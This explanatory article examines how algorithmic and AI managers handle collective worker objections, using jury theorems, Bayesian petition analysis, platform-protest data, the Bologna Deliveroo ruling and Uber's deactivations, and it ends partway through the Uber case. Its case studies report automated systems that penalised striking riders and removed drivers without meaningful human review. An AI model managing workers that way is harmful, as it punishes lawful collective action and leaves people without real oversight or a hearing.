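# How an AI manager should respond when the people it directs object as a group

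## What is an AI manager, and what counts as a collective objection?

An AI manager is a software system whose outputs are the default instructions for people's work. Examples include the dispatch algorithm that sends a courier to a restaurant, the program that sets a warehouse worker's hourly target, and the language-model agent that plans a project and messages its team. Organisations that use such systems practise algorithmic management. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines this in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as the use of software, with or without AI, to fully or partly automate what human managers have traditionally done. People who receive these instructions sometimes object as a group by signing petitions, refusing work, logging off together or going on strike. The system, or whoever runs it, must then either keep the instruction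 in force, suspend it, give way, or hand the dispute to somebody with authority.

"Manager" here means a position in a workplace, which even quite simple software can hold. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States about the AI systems they used every day. Five of them worked with software that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations on matters such as hiring. The researchers classed a system as a manager when the organisation expected people to follow its output and to justify any departure from it. A scan-reading program is an assistant under this definition, because overruling it is an ordinary part of a radiologist's job. A recruiting director, by contrast, described software that had no formal power to decide anything, but whose recommendations became the starting point, so that colleagues who disagreed had to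 explain themselves to the team.

### What these systems decide

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management. Instruction tools allocate schedules and activities, match clients to workers and give directions for a task. Monitoring tools log, for instance, work speed, location or the tone of phone calls. Evaluation tools set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or keep a leaderboard. A courier's instructions are mostly about which orders to deliver and which routes to take, while those for a picker, who collects goods from warehouse shelves, cover the next item and the pace. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) adds that algorithms increasingly influence pay and recommend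 disciplinary measures.

Firms use software to instruct workers far more often than to punish them. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the OECD found that 69 per cent of firms had instruction tools and 35 per cent had evaluation tools. Across all six countries it studied, only 14 per cent had tools that penalise poor performance. The OECD classes targets as evaluation, but a picker experiences a target as an instruction about how fast to move, and often as a warning too.

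### Fixed algorithms and language-model agents

A dispatch algorithm runs in a loop. It takes in the open orders, the position of each available courier and perhaps each courier's past speed. It scores the possible pairings of orders and couriers with a formula its designers chose, sends out the best pairing as an instruction, and starts again when the data change. Machine learning may supply some of the numbers in the formula, and those can shift as new data arrive, but the kinds of input and the goal stay fixed until a person changes them. Petitions are not an input, so if forty couriers write to the company, the algorithm assigns orders as before. If they log off instead, it has forty fewer couriers to assign but receives no information about why they left.

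A language-model agent can read the petition. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Manager Agent" that breaks a goal into tasks, assigns them to human and AI workers, monitors progress and replans. Its possible actions include reading a task's chat history, removing or reassigning the task, and messaging a worker. An agent with those powers could read a complaint, ask for evidence, reply and change the plan within minutes. The paper presents the Manager Agent as a research challenge, but broadly similar agents have now run a shop and a café.

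An AI manager can read an objection without giving it weight. Masters and colleagues tie the manager's reward, the score it tries to maximise, to the preferences of a "stakeholder", the human who sets the goal and may care about cost, speed and quality to different degrees. Each worker has a separate reward. A complaint about exhaustion therefore changes the manager's best course only if exhaustion harms the work, matters to the stakeholder, or affects a constraint that the plan has to respect.

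The same design puts the human "on the loop", meaning that a person keeps control of the high-level aims and oversight while the agent handles moment-to-moment operations. Workers who object to the agent can get a fluent answer from it, and their objection may go no further unless the agent passes it on. Couriers who object to a fixed algorithm, by contrast, have to find a human, because nothing else can receive their complaint.

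### How many firms use them

The latest European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer poll that the European Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up, but not the largest employers. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of these firms use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. Customer service and client relations, which need not involve directing anyone's work, were the most common use, at 47 per cent. Monitoring of performance and productivity stood at 36 per cent, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent.

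*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports those last percentages as shares of the firms that already use the tools, most of which called their use limited and experimental. On that reading, about 15 per cent of all firms polled monitor performance with such software, and about 13 per cent use it for logistics, planning or scheduling. Those figures are a better guide than 42 per cent to how many smaller European firms have anything like an AI manager.

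Ninety per cent of the firms told the pollsters that people make the decisions, and they put fully automated decisions at 2 per cent. Almost half, 49 per cent, do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. These answers are not enough to conclude that AI managers are rare in these companies. In the recruiting director's account, a person also made the final choice, but had to defend it only when it differed from the software's. The published results do not separate human decisions of that kind from independent ones.

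The OECD's numbers are much higher: 90 per cent of firms in the United States, 79 per cent on average in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The OECD attributes these high rates to its broad definition, which counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of the fifteen tools, including software that only collects data on workers without processing it. The European Commission surveyed workers instead, and 30 per cent said they used AI tools at work (*Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools*, 2025). Using a tool does not necessarily mean taking instructions from it, however.

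### The parties

The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI manager and is responsible for it, usually an employer or a platform company. The developer builds the underlying model and sets rules for its behaviour. With a language-model agent these are often different companies, and the deployer may buy from a vendor whose scheduling product runs on the developer's model. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that the employer must remain responsible even when an outside vendor supplies the software, and that vendors should also answer for flawed systems. But within firms, 28 per cent of managers who use these tools told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the concern they raised most often.

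Directed workers are the people who receive the instructions, whether they are employees or self-employed. The results also affect other people, such as customers waiting for a parcel, supervisors who have to enforce a target they did not set, and colleagues who can't start their task until someone else finishes. A supply-chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when someone ignores the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". A group of objectors therefore rarely includes everyone the decision affects, even if every directed worker joins.

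### Collective objections

A collective objection is a challenge to a decision or rule that several affected people make together. *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the main American law on organising at work, gives typical examples, including a petition for better hours, a joint refusal to work in unsafe conditions, and several co-workers going together to their employer, a government agency or the media. Platform workers can also log off en masse, and any group may speak through a representative. According to the guide, the law also protects two colleagues who just discuss their pay, but their talk becomes an objection only when they put a challenge to someone.

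A single person can deliver a collective objection. OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness* describes the Board's long-standing test, which asks whether an employee acts "with or on the authority of other employees" or solely on their own behalf. Someone who tries to start group action, or who brings a truly group complaint to management, also meets the test. When one employee simply speaks up in front of others, the Board now considers all the circumstances. The NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, a collection of cases, includes one in which a worker delivered a petition signed by several dozen welders on temporary visas about poor living conditions and irregular hours. That worker was threatened with deportation and lost the job the same day. These tests decide whom an American statute protects. What the law requires of a deployer is a separate matter, but the tests' distinction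 between a group's challenge and one person's is useful anywhere.

A fictional warehouse illustrates that distinction. Its AI manager raises the target for 60 pickers from 100 to 120 items an hour, and 36 of them sign a statement that the new pace is causing injuries.

The new target allows 30 seconds per item, down from 36. Three-fifths of the pickers have signed the statement. The other 24 may disagree, be afraid to sign or have had the day off. The signers claim as fact that the pace injures people, and they implicitly demand a slower one. A reader could accept the claim and still doubt that returning to the old target is the right remedy.

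Suppose instead that 36 pickers had each reported a sore shoulder through an app, without knowing about the others. The deployer would have 36 separate complaints. Someone who put them together might find a shared problem, but the pickers would have made no common demand, and the deployer would have nobody to negotiate with. Or suppose that one picker with an old back injury asked for a lower target. That is an individual appeal, and the deployer could grant it in full while the other 59 kept working at 120.

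Quitting is different from striking. CBS, the Dutch statistics office, defines a strike as a temporary stoppage by which employees try to get their demands met. Strikers intend to return on different terms, while a picker who resigns ends the relationship, usually without making a demand. An AI manager that tracks only headcount may record a strike and a wave of resignations in much the same way for the first few days.

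The 36 signers dispute a rule that applies to everyone on every shift, so their statement is a pattern-level challenge, meaning one that concerns how a system treats people over many decisions rather than one decision about one person. Lee and colleagues found that workers under AI managers needed a way to make this kind of challenge, along with openness about how the software allocates work and a chance to talk things over with managers and peers. A crew member at a restaurant or café chain asked why the software always put the same colleague at the bar, and guessed that speed was the reason but could not check. Correcting one day's rota would not have answered the question. Contestability means that the people affected by a system can challenge its decisions, be heard and obtain a correction. For complaints like the crew member's, they need access to the allocation criteria and the record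 of past allocations, as well as a form for disputing a single shift. Pattern-level challenges are often collective objections, but one worker can also bring one alone.

### Continue, escalate, pause and defer

Continuing means keeping the contested instruction in force, which a fixed algorithm does by default. In the warehouse, the target stays at 120 whether the AI manager has assessed the statement and found it weak or cannot read it at all.

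To escalate is to pass the objection, with the evidence, to a human who has authority to change the decision. A ticket reading only "pickers unhappy with target" falls short because it leaves out the evidence, and so does a full report sent to a shift supervisor who cannot change the target. In the warehouse, the AI manager would send the statement, the number of signatures, the injury records and the pick rates to someone who can set the target.

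An AI manager pauses when it suspends the contested instruction and returns to the previous one until someone with authority decides. The pickers, for example, go back to 100 items an hour. The manager defers when it adopts what the group asks for. If the signers want the old target back, deferring also produces 100 items an hour, but it drops the higher target unless somebody proposes it again, while a pause leaves that target pending a human decision. Pausing and deferring also have different results when a group asks for something new, such as a target of 90 or an extra break, because a pause can only restore what was there before.

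Continuing, pausing and deferring each determine which target applies now, so the AI manager can choose only one of them at a time for a given instruction. Escalating determines who decides next, so it can be combined with any of the three. For example, the AI manager can send the dispute to the operations director while either keeping the target at 120 or pausing it. A pause depends on escalation, because if nobody with authority hears of the dispute, the provisional target of 100 lasts indefinitely and the AI manager has effectively deferred. Responses can also follow one another, as when a system continues for an hour while it checks the injury log and then pauses.

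Some outcomes fall between these terms. Lowering the target to 110, or returning only the night shift to 100, grants part of what the signers want. An AI manager accommodates an objection when it changes anything in response, whether by pausing, deferring or granting part of the demand. Escalation alone is not accommodation, because the pickers' work stays the same until the human acts. The deployer's permissions determine which of these steps an AI manager can take. An agent that may message supervisors but not edit targets can escalate and recommend a pause, but the pickers keep working at 120 until a supervisor agrees.

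## How strong is a group's objection as evidence that a decision is wrong?

The number of signatures on the pickers' statement, 36 out of 60, matters less than it seems to as evidence that the new pace is injuring people. What the pickers could observe and how many of them reached their view separately can matter much more.

### What workers can observe

An AI manager works from the data its designers chose to collect. Pick rates are easy to log, but a sore shoulder isn't recorded until somebody reports it, and a pallet blocking an aisle may appear only as a few slow picks. A courier can see ice on a road that the routing software still rates as the fastest route.

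Managers make similar complaints about software that directs them. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, describes Amazon warehouse managers who repeatedly overrode staffing recommendations. Some said the system pulled people out of areas that urgently needed them, and one complained that it ignored individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. Amazon replied that these were a few managers' experiences, and it reportedly plans controls to reduce overrides. The article gives no output figures that would show who was right.

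People who override software are sometimes wrong. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews field studies of overrides, including one by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer. Merchants there rejected a tool's recommendations 71 per cent of the time, which cut profitability by 5.77 per cent. However, their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little sales history to work from. Local knowledge seems to be most useful where the system has the least data. This applies to a pace that nobody has worked before, since there is no injury record for it yet.

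### A field test in Alibaba's warehouses

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether workers' departures from an algorithm's instructions carry information that a company can use. The researchers studied packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm designed to waste as little box space as possible prescribed which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

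They did so for two reasons. Sometimes a packer had information that the algorithm lacked. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the algorithm ignored whether items could be folded or squashed, so a packer holding a soft jacket might see that a smaller box would do. In other cases the prescribed arrangement was fiddly, and a packer who could not or would not reproduce it used a larger box. Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, reports that roughly three-quarters of all switches were to larger boxes, and that these switches increased packing time by 50 per cent.

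The researchers then built a second algorithm that used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and that prescribed the larger box for those packages from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to another abstract of the paper (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). For the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time by 4.5 per cent. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save more than $2.6 million a year, even though larger boxes may cost more.

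The packers' departures from the instructions carried useful information, but most of it was not about the algorithm choosing the wrong size of box. Switches to smaller boxes revealed a fact about the goods. Switches to larger boxes showed how hard the instructions were to carry out, and Alibaba gained by planning for that. The trial tested only the switches to larger boxes, and it measured success by the company's own criteria. The packers also acted one package at a time and were not bargaining with anyone, so their choices are easier to interpret than a sheet of paper with thirty-six names on it.

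### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

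The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of five is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 61 is right about 94 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is only 40 per cent, the majority in a group of 61 is wrong about 94 per cent of the time.

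Judgments in a workplace are rarely independent. Even people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake, because their judgments have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and conditions such as noise or heat. If sixty pickers have all heard the same false story about an accident, many of them will be wrong. The entry also describes a later theorem that allows for common causes, in which larger groups still do better than small ones, but even an enormous group is right only about as often as the shared evidence points to the right answer.

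### The 60 pickers and Bayes' rule

A petition differs from a vote because a picker who does not sign has not voted for "safe". Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, accounts for this by comparing how likely the signatures would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. In its simplest form, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the signatures equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio.

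Suppose the deployer puts the probability that the pace is unsafe at 0.2, or odds of 0.25, before the petition, and that each picker signs with probability 0.6 if the pace is unsafe and 0.4 if it is safe, since some people will sign either way. These figures are invented. If the pickers decide independently, each signature multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each missing signature divides them by 1.5. With 36 signatures and 24 missing, the likelihood ratio is 1.5¹², or about 130. This raises the odds to about 32 and the probability that the pace is unsafe to about 0.97.

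Now suppose the pickers work in five crews and everyone in a crew follows its most experienced member. There are then only five independent opinions, split three to two. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 0.27. Whether that is enough to act on depends partly on how much harm a pause would do.

Sixty opinions can be worth only five independent ones even if people copy each other less than half the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper about teams of language models, uses an approximation that also applies to people: n votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 60 votes to be worth five, ρ has to be about 0.19. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows how much copying would produce that correlation. If each voter copies a leader with probability π and otherwise uses their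 own judgment, and the leader is no better informed than anyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0.19 therefore means that each picker copies one respected colleague about 43 per cent of the time. More signatures would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number of opinions stays below six however many people sign.

Copying can also make a large majority confidently wrong. If the leader is mistaken, only the pickers who think for themselves can be right. They are right 60 per cent of the time, so the expected share of correct votes is 0.6 × (1 − π). This share falls below one half when π exceeds one sixth, which is also the limit that the theorem in Karge gives for voters this accurate.

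Talking before signing can also make a group's objection better evidence. Deliberation makes people's judgments more alike, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also gives each person more sources to judge from. Suppose each of the five crews compared injuries and read the accident log, and so would sign with probability 0.9 if the pace were unsafe and 0.1 if it were safe. The same three-to-two split would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the probability to 0.69. It therefore helps to ask how the signers reached their view. Injury reports that predate the petition, or matching accounts from shifts that never meet, are better evidence than ten more signatures.

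### Why the count can be too high or too low

Some people sign without believing the claim, perhaps because a friend is collecting signatures or because safety is the group's strongest argument in a dispute that is really about pay. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) includes strategic voting, deliberation and common sources of information among the reasons why votes become correlated. In the Bayesian model, these motives raise the chance that a picker signs when the pace is safe. If that chance is 0.55 instead of 0.4, the 36 signatures raise the probability of danger from 0.2 to only 0.25, even if every picker decides alone. The claim may still be true, but the signatures are poor evidence for it, so the manager has to rely more on the injury log.

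Fear has the opposite effect. Suppose that fear of reprisals halves the original probabilities of signing, to 0.3 if the pace is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe, and that 24 pickers sign. The likelihood ratio is about 138, so these 24 signatures are slightly stronger evidence than 36 from people with nothing to fear. An AI manager that still assumed 0.6 and 0.4 would reach the opposite conclusion, putting the probability that the pace is unsafe at 0.002.

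There is good evidence that fear suppresses complaints where the danger is real. Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, studied complaints from agriculture, construction and manufacturing to OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator. On average, complaints were more frequent where injuries had been more frequent the year before. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries went up and complaints went down. To test whether fear of deportation was a cause, the researchers used the staggered introduction, between 2008 and 2013, of a programme that required local agencies to share arrested people's fingerprints with immigration officers. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18 per cent in an all-Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers, and raised injuries by at least 16 per cent. They had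 no data on the make-up of individual workplaces, so they used averages for each industry and county.

Both effects disappeared where a union represented the workers, which Grittner and Johnson attribute to the protection that unions give to anonymous complaints. They also cite earlier work on other barriers to complaining, such as not speaking the language or not knowing how to complain. Even a worker without those problems may keep quiet, because complaining means taking a personal risk for a benefit that everyone shares.

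Warehouse workers may also have reason to be careful. Press (2026), in *Amazon's Organizing Map*, reports on internal documents made public through a labour case in British Columbia. The documents show that Amazon sorted its sites by how likely it thought workers were to organise, and recorded workers' complaints at each one. A worker who suspects that such records exist has a reason not to sign a group objection.

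The people worst affected may also have left. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "voice", trying to change conditions from the inside, for example by complaining, from "exit", which is leaving. Suppose ten of the 36 signers had hurt their shoulders and resigned a month before the petition, and their replacements did not sign because they had not yet had time to get hurt. Only 26 of the 60 people would then have signed. With the original probabilities, the likelihood ratio would be about 1/26 and the probability of danger would drop to 0.01. The pace would look safe because people injured by it had left. Anyone who counts signatures at a workplace with high turnover should also look at who left and why.

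Workers can put pressure on a company by quitting, even without a petition. A former manager at Amazon's Phoenix warehouses told Recode, in an interview that Fortune (2022) carried, that the company was so worried about losing people that it rolled back the policies its managers had to enforce. But an AI manager would need other records to work out whether people resigned because of the pace, the pay or a new employer nearby.

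### Claims of fact and claims of interest

These calculations make sense only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the controversial premise of all jury theorems. "The pace injures people" meets that condition, but "the pay is too low" usually does not. If 36 people sign a complaint about pay, their signatures show a preference for more money, which helps to predict a strike or a wave of resignations. It also matters less whether the signers formed their views independently, because someone who began to want higher pay after talking to a colleague still wants it.

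Actual complaints tend to mix factual claims with disagreements that facts alone can't settle. Press describes documents listing complaints at a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York, about pay, time off in bad weather, and shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries. A manager can check for a shortage of scanners by counting them, but can't settle a complaint about pay that way. Complaints about pay can still contain factual claims, such as that two couriers earned different amounts for the same trip, and some platform workers have audited their own pay records to check.

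Complaints about fairness are harder to classify. Olin Business School (2021) describes a 15-day trial in another Alibaba warehouse, in which 50 pickers received their lists of items either from a machine or from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm. The pickers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer and worked 17 to 19 per cent faster. The trial was small, with 108 daily questionnaires, but it suggests that a group's sense of unfairness can change while the method of sharing out the work stays the same. The feeling can still be rational, because a person who hands out work can play favourites. A complaint that the allocation is unfair may be partly about some pickers getting heavier lists, which the records can confirm or refute, and partly about who ought to decide, which they can't settle.

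### When most of the group benefits

Suppose the higher target comes with a bonus, and only six pickers object. They are the only ones who work in an aisle with heavy goods on high shelves, and all six say the pace there is hurting them. The other 54 don't lift anything in that aisle and don't want to lose the bonus, so their silence is hardly evidence that the aisle is safe. Counting it as such would wrongly reduce the probability that the six are right to almost zero. If only the six count, and they judged independently, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁶, about 11, and the probability that the aisle is unsafe rises from 0.2 to 0.74.

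A mathematical result supports giving more weight to people who are better placed to judge. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails for an arbitrary sequence of voters, but weighting the votes can restore it if the weights correlate well enough with the quality of the voters' judgment. The weights are hard to choose. Anyone could declare the six people who signed to be the experts, and by that method every minority would count as a unanimous group. The choice of experts has to be based on something independent of the signatures, such as the rota that shows who works in the aisle.

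If the injury log then confirms what the six reported, the other 54 may accept that the pace hurts their colleagues and still want the bonus. The dispute would then be about whether the bonus justifies the injuries. The size of the majority shows how widely people want the bonus, but it isn't evidence on that question.

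## What happened when delivery and ride-hailing workers protested against platform algorithms?

Couriers and drivers who work through an app get most of their instructions from software, and they protest often. *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective* (Umney, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) records 1,271 protests by platform workers between January 2017 and August 2020, almost one a day. Nearly all were in meal delivery and ride-hailing. The count has since reached almost 2,000, according to WageIndicator's *Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest*.

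Most of these protests involved 11 to 99 workers, and they tended to last a day. Workers went on strike or logged off in 38 per cent of cases, demonstrated in 36 per cent and took legal action in 16 per cent. Informal groups took part in 80 per cent of protests, and unions in about a third. In a third of protests, workers from different platforms acted together, so each company would have seen only part of the group that was objecting.

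The table gives the percentage of protests in which each issue was a cause, from Umney and colleagues. One protest could have several causes.

| Issue | All regions | Europe | Asia | North America | Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 63.4 | 62.1 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 50.4 |
| Employment status | 20.2 | 30.1 | 5.7 | 37.1 | 13.3 |
| Health and safety | 19.1 | 7.2 | 14.0 | 14.8 | 46.7 |
| Running costs and equipment | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
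| Deactivation | 5.7 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Union representation | 5.6 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Working hours | 4.8 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Deactivation, in which a platform shuts a worker out of the app, was a cause of fewer than 6 per cent of protests, though it is the cause most obviously related to algorithmic management. Umney and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected pay and should be careful not to exaggerate how new these disputes are.

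Platform software can determine workers' pay. In a Dutch collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber's system sets the driver's fee for each ride and decides which driver gets it, without human intervention. If that is right, a driver who objects to low fares is also objecting to an algorithm, though a journalist would probably report only that drivers want more money.

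Deactivation may also be rare in the figures because a driver who has lost access to the app has no work to withdraw. Umney and colleagues found that protests over pay, hours and costs were associated with strikes and log-offs, while those over employment status, union representation, safety and deactivation were associated with legal action. A company that watches only for log-offs would tend to miss the second group of grievances.

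The Leeds Index depends mostly on news reports. Arets points out in *How and why does the platform worker protest?* that these reports deal with isolated incidents and often give little background. The Index also misses protests that no journalist noticed and covert tactics such as gaming an algorithm. Because some governments suppress coverage of labour unrest, the researchers added 160 Chinese protests from a separate strike map, about one in eight of their total. They analysed causes, methods and participants but not results, so the Index can't show how often protests succeed. Individual disputes are a better source on outcomes, but the well-documented ones are mostly those that reached a court.

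### How Deliveroo's booking system scored a strike

In December 2019 three local unions in Bologna sued Deliveroo, the meal-delivery company, over the tool its Italian riders used to book shifts. The order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) describes this tool in detail. Commentators often call it "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was its separate dispatch algorithm, which assigned orders and had nothing to do with the riders' scores.

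Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar to riders in three stages. The 15 per cent with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent from 3 p.m. and everybody else from 5 p.m. Later groups chose from the hours that earlier ones had left. Antonio Prisco, a rider whom the unions called as a witness, had been in all three groups. He estimated that the first could book as many as 40 hours, the second 13 to 17, and the third 1 or 2. His figures reflect one person's experience, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that riders in the first group had more choice.

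Two measures determined the score. "Reliability" depended on how often a rider failed to log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked session. "Participation" counted how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when most people order food. According to *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), the calculation covered the last 14 working days.

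Suppose a rider has booked Saturday from 8 to 10 p.m. and wants to join a strike that evening. If the rider stays home, the session counts as missed, which lowers reliability and possibly participation, since these are peak hours. If the rider cancels more than 24 hours ahead, the score is protected, but Deliveroo has time to find a replacement and the strike has no effect. If the rider cancels later, the day counts towards the score and may lower it. Prisco testified that late cancellations had reduced his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third.

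Deliveroo suggested that a rider could also log in and not deliver anything. But the app used location tracking and accepted a log-in only from inside the booked zone, so a rider would have had to go there to strike this way. The judge, Chiara Zompì, considered that requirement incompatible with the right to strike.

Deliveroo's system recorded whether riders logged in on time, and it recorded a rider on strike the same way as one who had overslept. The rider's score fell, which meant a later booking time, when fewer shifts were left. Strikers could therefore lose access to shifts without anyone at Deliveroo having to identify them or decide to punish them.

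The ranking probably hurt riders more when they joined a small strike than a large one. Each booking group was a fixed percentage of all riders, so a rider's score mattered only in comparison with other riders' scores. If every rider missed the same evening and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same and nobody would change group. If ten of the top 15 in a town with 100 riders stayed away and everyone else worked, those ten could fall behind colleagues and lose their places at 11 a.m. to them. The first people to join a protest would risk the most, and they would have to join before knowing how many others would follow.

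A lower score could also last a long time. A rider who works five days a week would take just under three weeks to replace 14 working days with new ones, while a rider who has dropped to the last group and finds one shift a week would take more than three months. Both figures are approximate because Deliveroo never disclosed the exact formula.

This limits what anyone can infer from a low turnout. Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that whenever the union proposed a strike, riders replied that they would lose future work as well as that day's pay. Some of those who kept working may have agreed with the strikers, just as some pickers who fear reprisals don't sign a petition.

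The score treated each absence as a separate lapse, although the company's data could have shown when absences were collective. If 40 riders had booked a zone for Saturday evening and each normally had a 5 per cent chance of not appearing, two absences would be ordinary. If the riders acted independently, the chance of 20 absences would be less than one in a trillion, so 20 absences would mean that something had affected the riders together, such as a strike, a storm or a fault in the app.

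### The Bologna ruling

On 31 December 2020 the judge ruled that the booking system was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the company intended. Italian law protects people from discrimination over their beliefs, and she followed a recent decision of the country's highest court in counting union commitment as a belief.

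Both sides agreed that the system ignored the reasons for an absence. The unions called this "blindness" and Deliveroo called it a lack of awareness. Deliveroo argued that the riders were self-employed, so their reasons were not its concern. It also argued that booking was optional and that the system helped riders as a whole, because they could take sessions that colleagues had cancelled.

The judge objected that riders who missed a session had no way to justify it, even with a good legal reason such as a strike, an illness or a sick child. She did not object to rewarding early cancellation. Riders could also log in without a booking, but she gave this little weight because it worked only where a session was still free. Prisco said he had never found a free session.

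Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, also revealed that the company made exceptions in two cases. If an accident stopped a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, staff could use a program that simulated attendance and restored the rider's score. Internal procedures allowed no other exceptions. The judge concluded from this that Deliveroo had consciously chosen to treat a strike like any other absence.

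Her conclusion does not require that anyone meant to penalise strikers. The unions went further and alleged that Deliveroo had introduced the ranking just as riders began to organise their first stoppages in 2017 and 2018, but the ruling did not depend on this. Deliveroo had a way of correcting scores and a list of absences that qualified for correction, so leaving strikes off the list was a decision, even if the people who drew it up never thought about strikes.

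The unions won without seeing the algorithm. They relied on the standard contract, pages from Deliveroo's website that warned riders about missed sessions, and witnesses. In Italian discrimination cases, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. Deliveroo then had to explain how it calculated the scores and why it needed to calculate them that way, and it did not satisfy the judge on either point. The unions also did not have to name any rider who had lost shifts, so the complaint could go ahead without anyone risking their own account, which matters where workers are afraid.

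The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the decision on its website, in the app's FAQ and, as an extract, in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. It could not order the company to stop ranking riders, because Deliveroo had dropped staggered booking on 2 November 2020, almost a year into the case and eight weeks before the ruling. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have played a part, but Deliveroo never conceded this, and the judge found no sign that it had made the change to end the alleged discrimination.

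After the ruling, a Deliveroo spokesperson told Vice that the company no longer used the system in Italy or anywhere else (*Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*). The spokesperson also said that riders had complete flexibility and that more than 80 per cent of them valued this above all else in the latest survey. Even if that is accurate, it does not answer the unions' complaint, because a rider can want flexible hours and also want to strike without losing next week's shifts.

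Deliveroo changed more than the judge's reasoning required. The company could have kept the ranking and excused absences for strikes. Asking each rider for a reason would have given it a list of strikers, but it could have avoided that by leaving the whole day of a strike out of everyone's score. Dropping the ranking removed the penalty, but it also took first choice of shifts away from riders who had earned it by turning up, and some of them may well have preferred the old system.

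### Uber's dismissals and the human reviewers

Several drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it shut them out, giving protection against fraud as its reason. Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making* puts their number at four. Uber had told them that they had broken their contracts by committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, nobody at the company spoke to them or heard their side before they lost their income. Uber called the decisions final, with no possibility of reactivation, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

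The drivers were contesting decisions about themselves, and each case could have had a different answer. But they sued together, with the support of a drivers' union, and challenged the whole process by asking whether a person had really made the decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone. Uber replied that employees on its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

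On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that defence. The lower court had accepted the reviews, but the appeal court found that they were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. The appeal judges lacked evidence of what the reviewers did. WageIndicator reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

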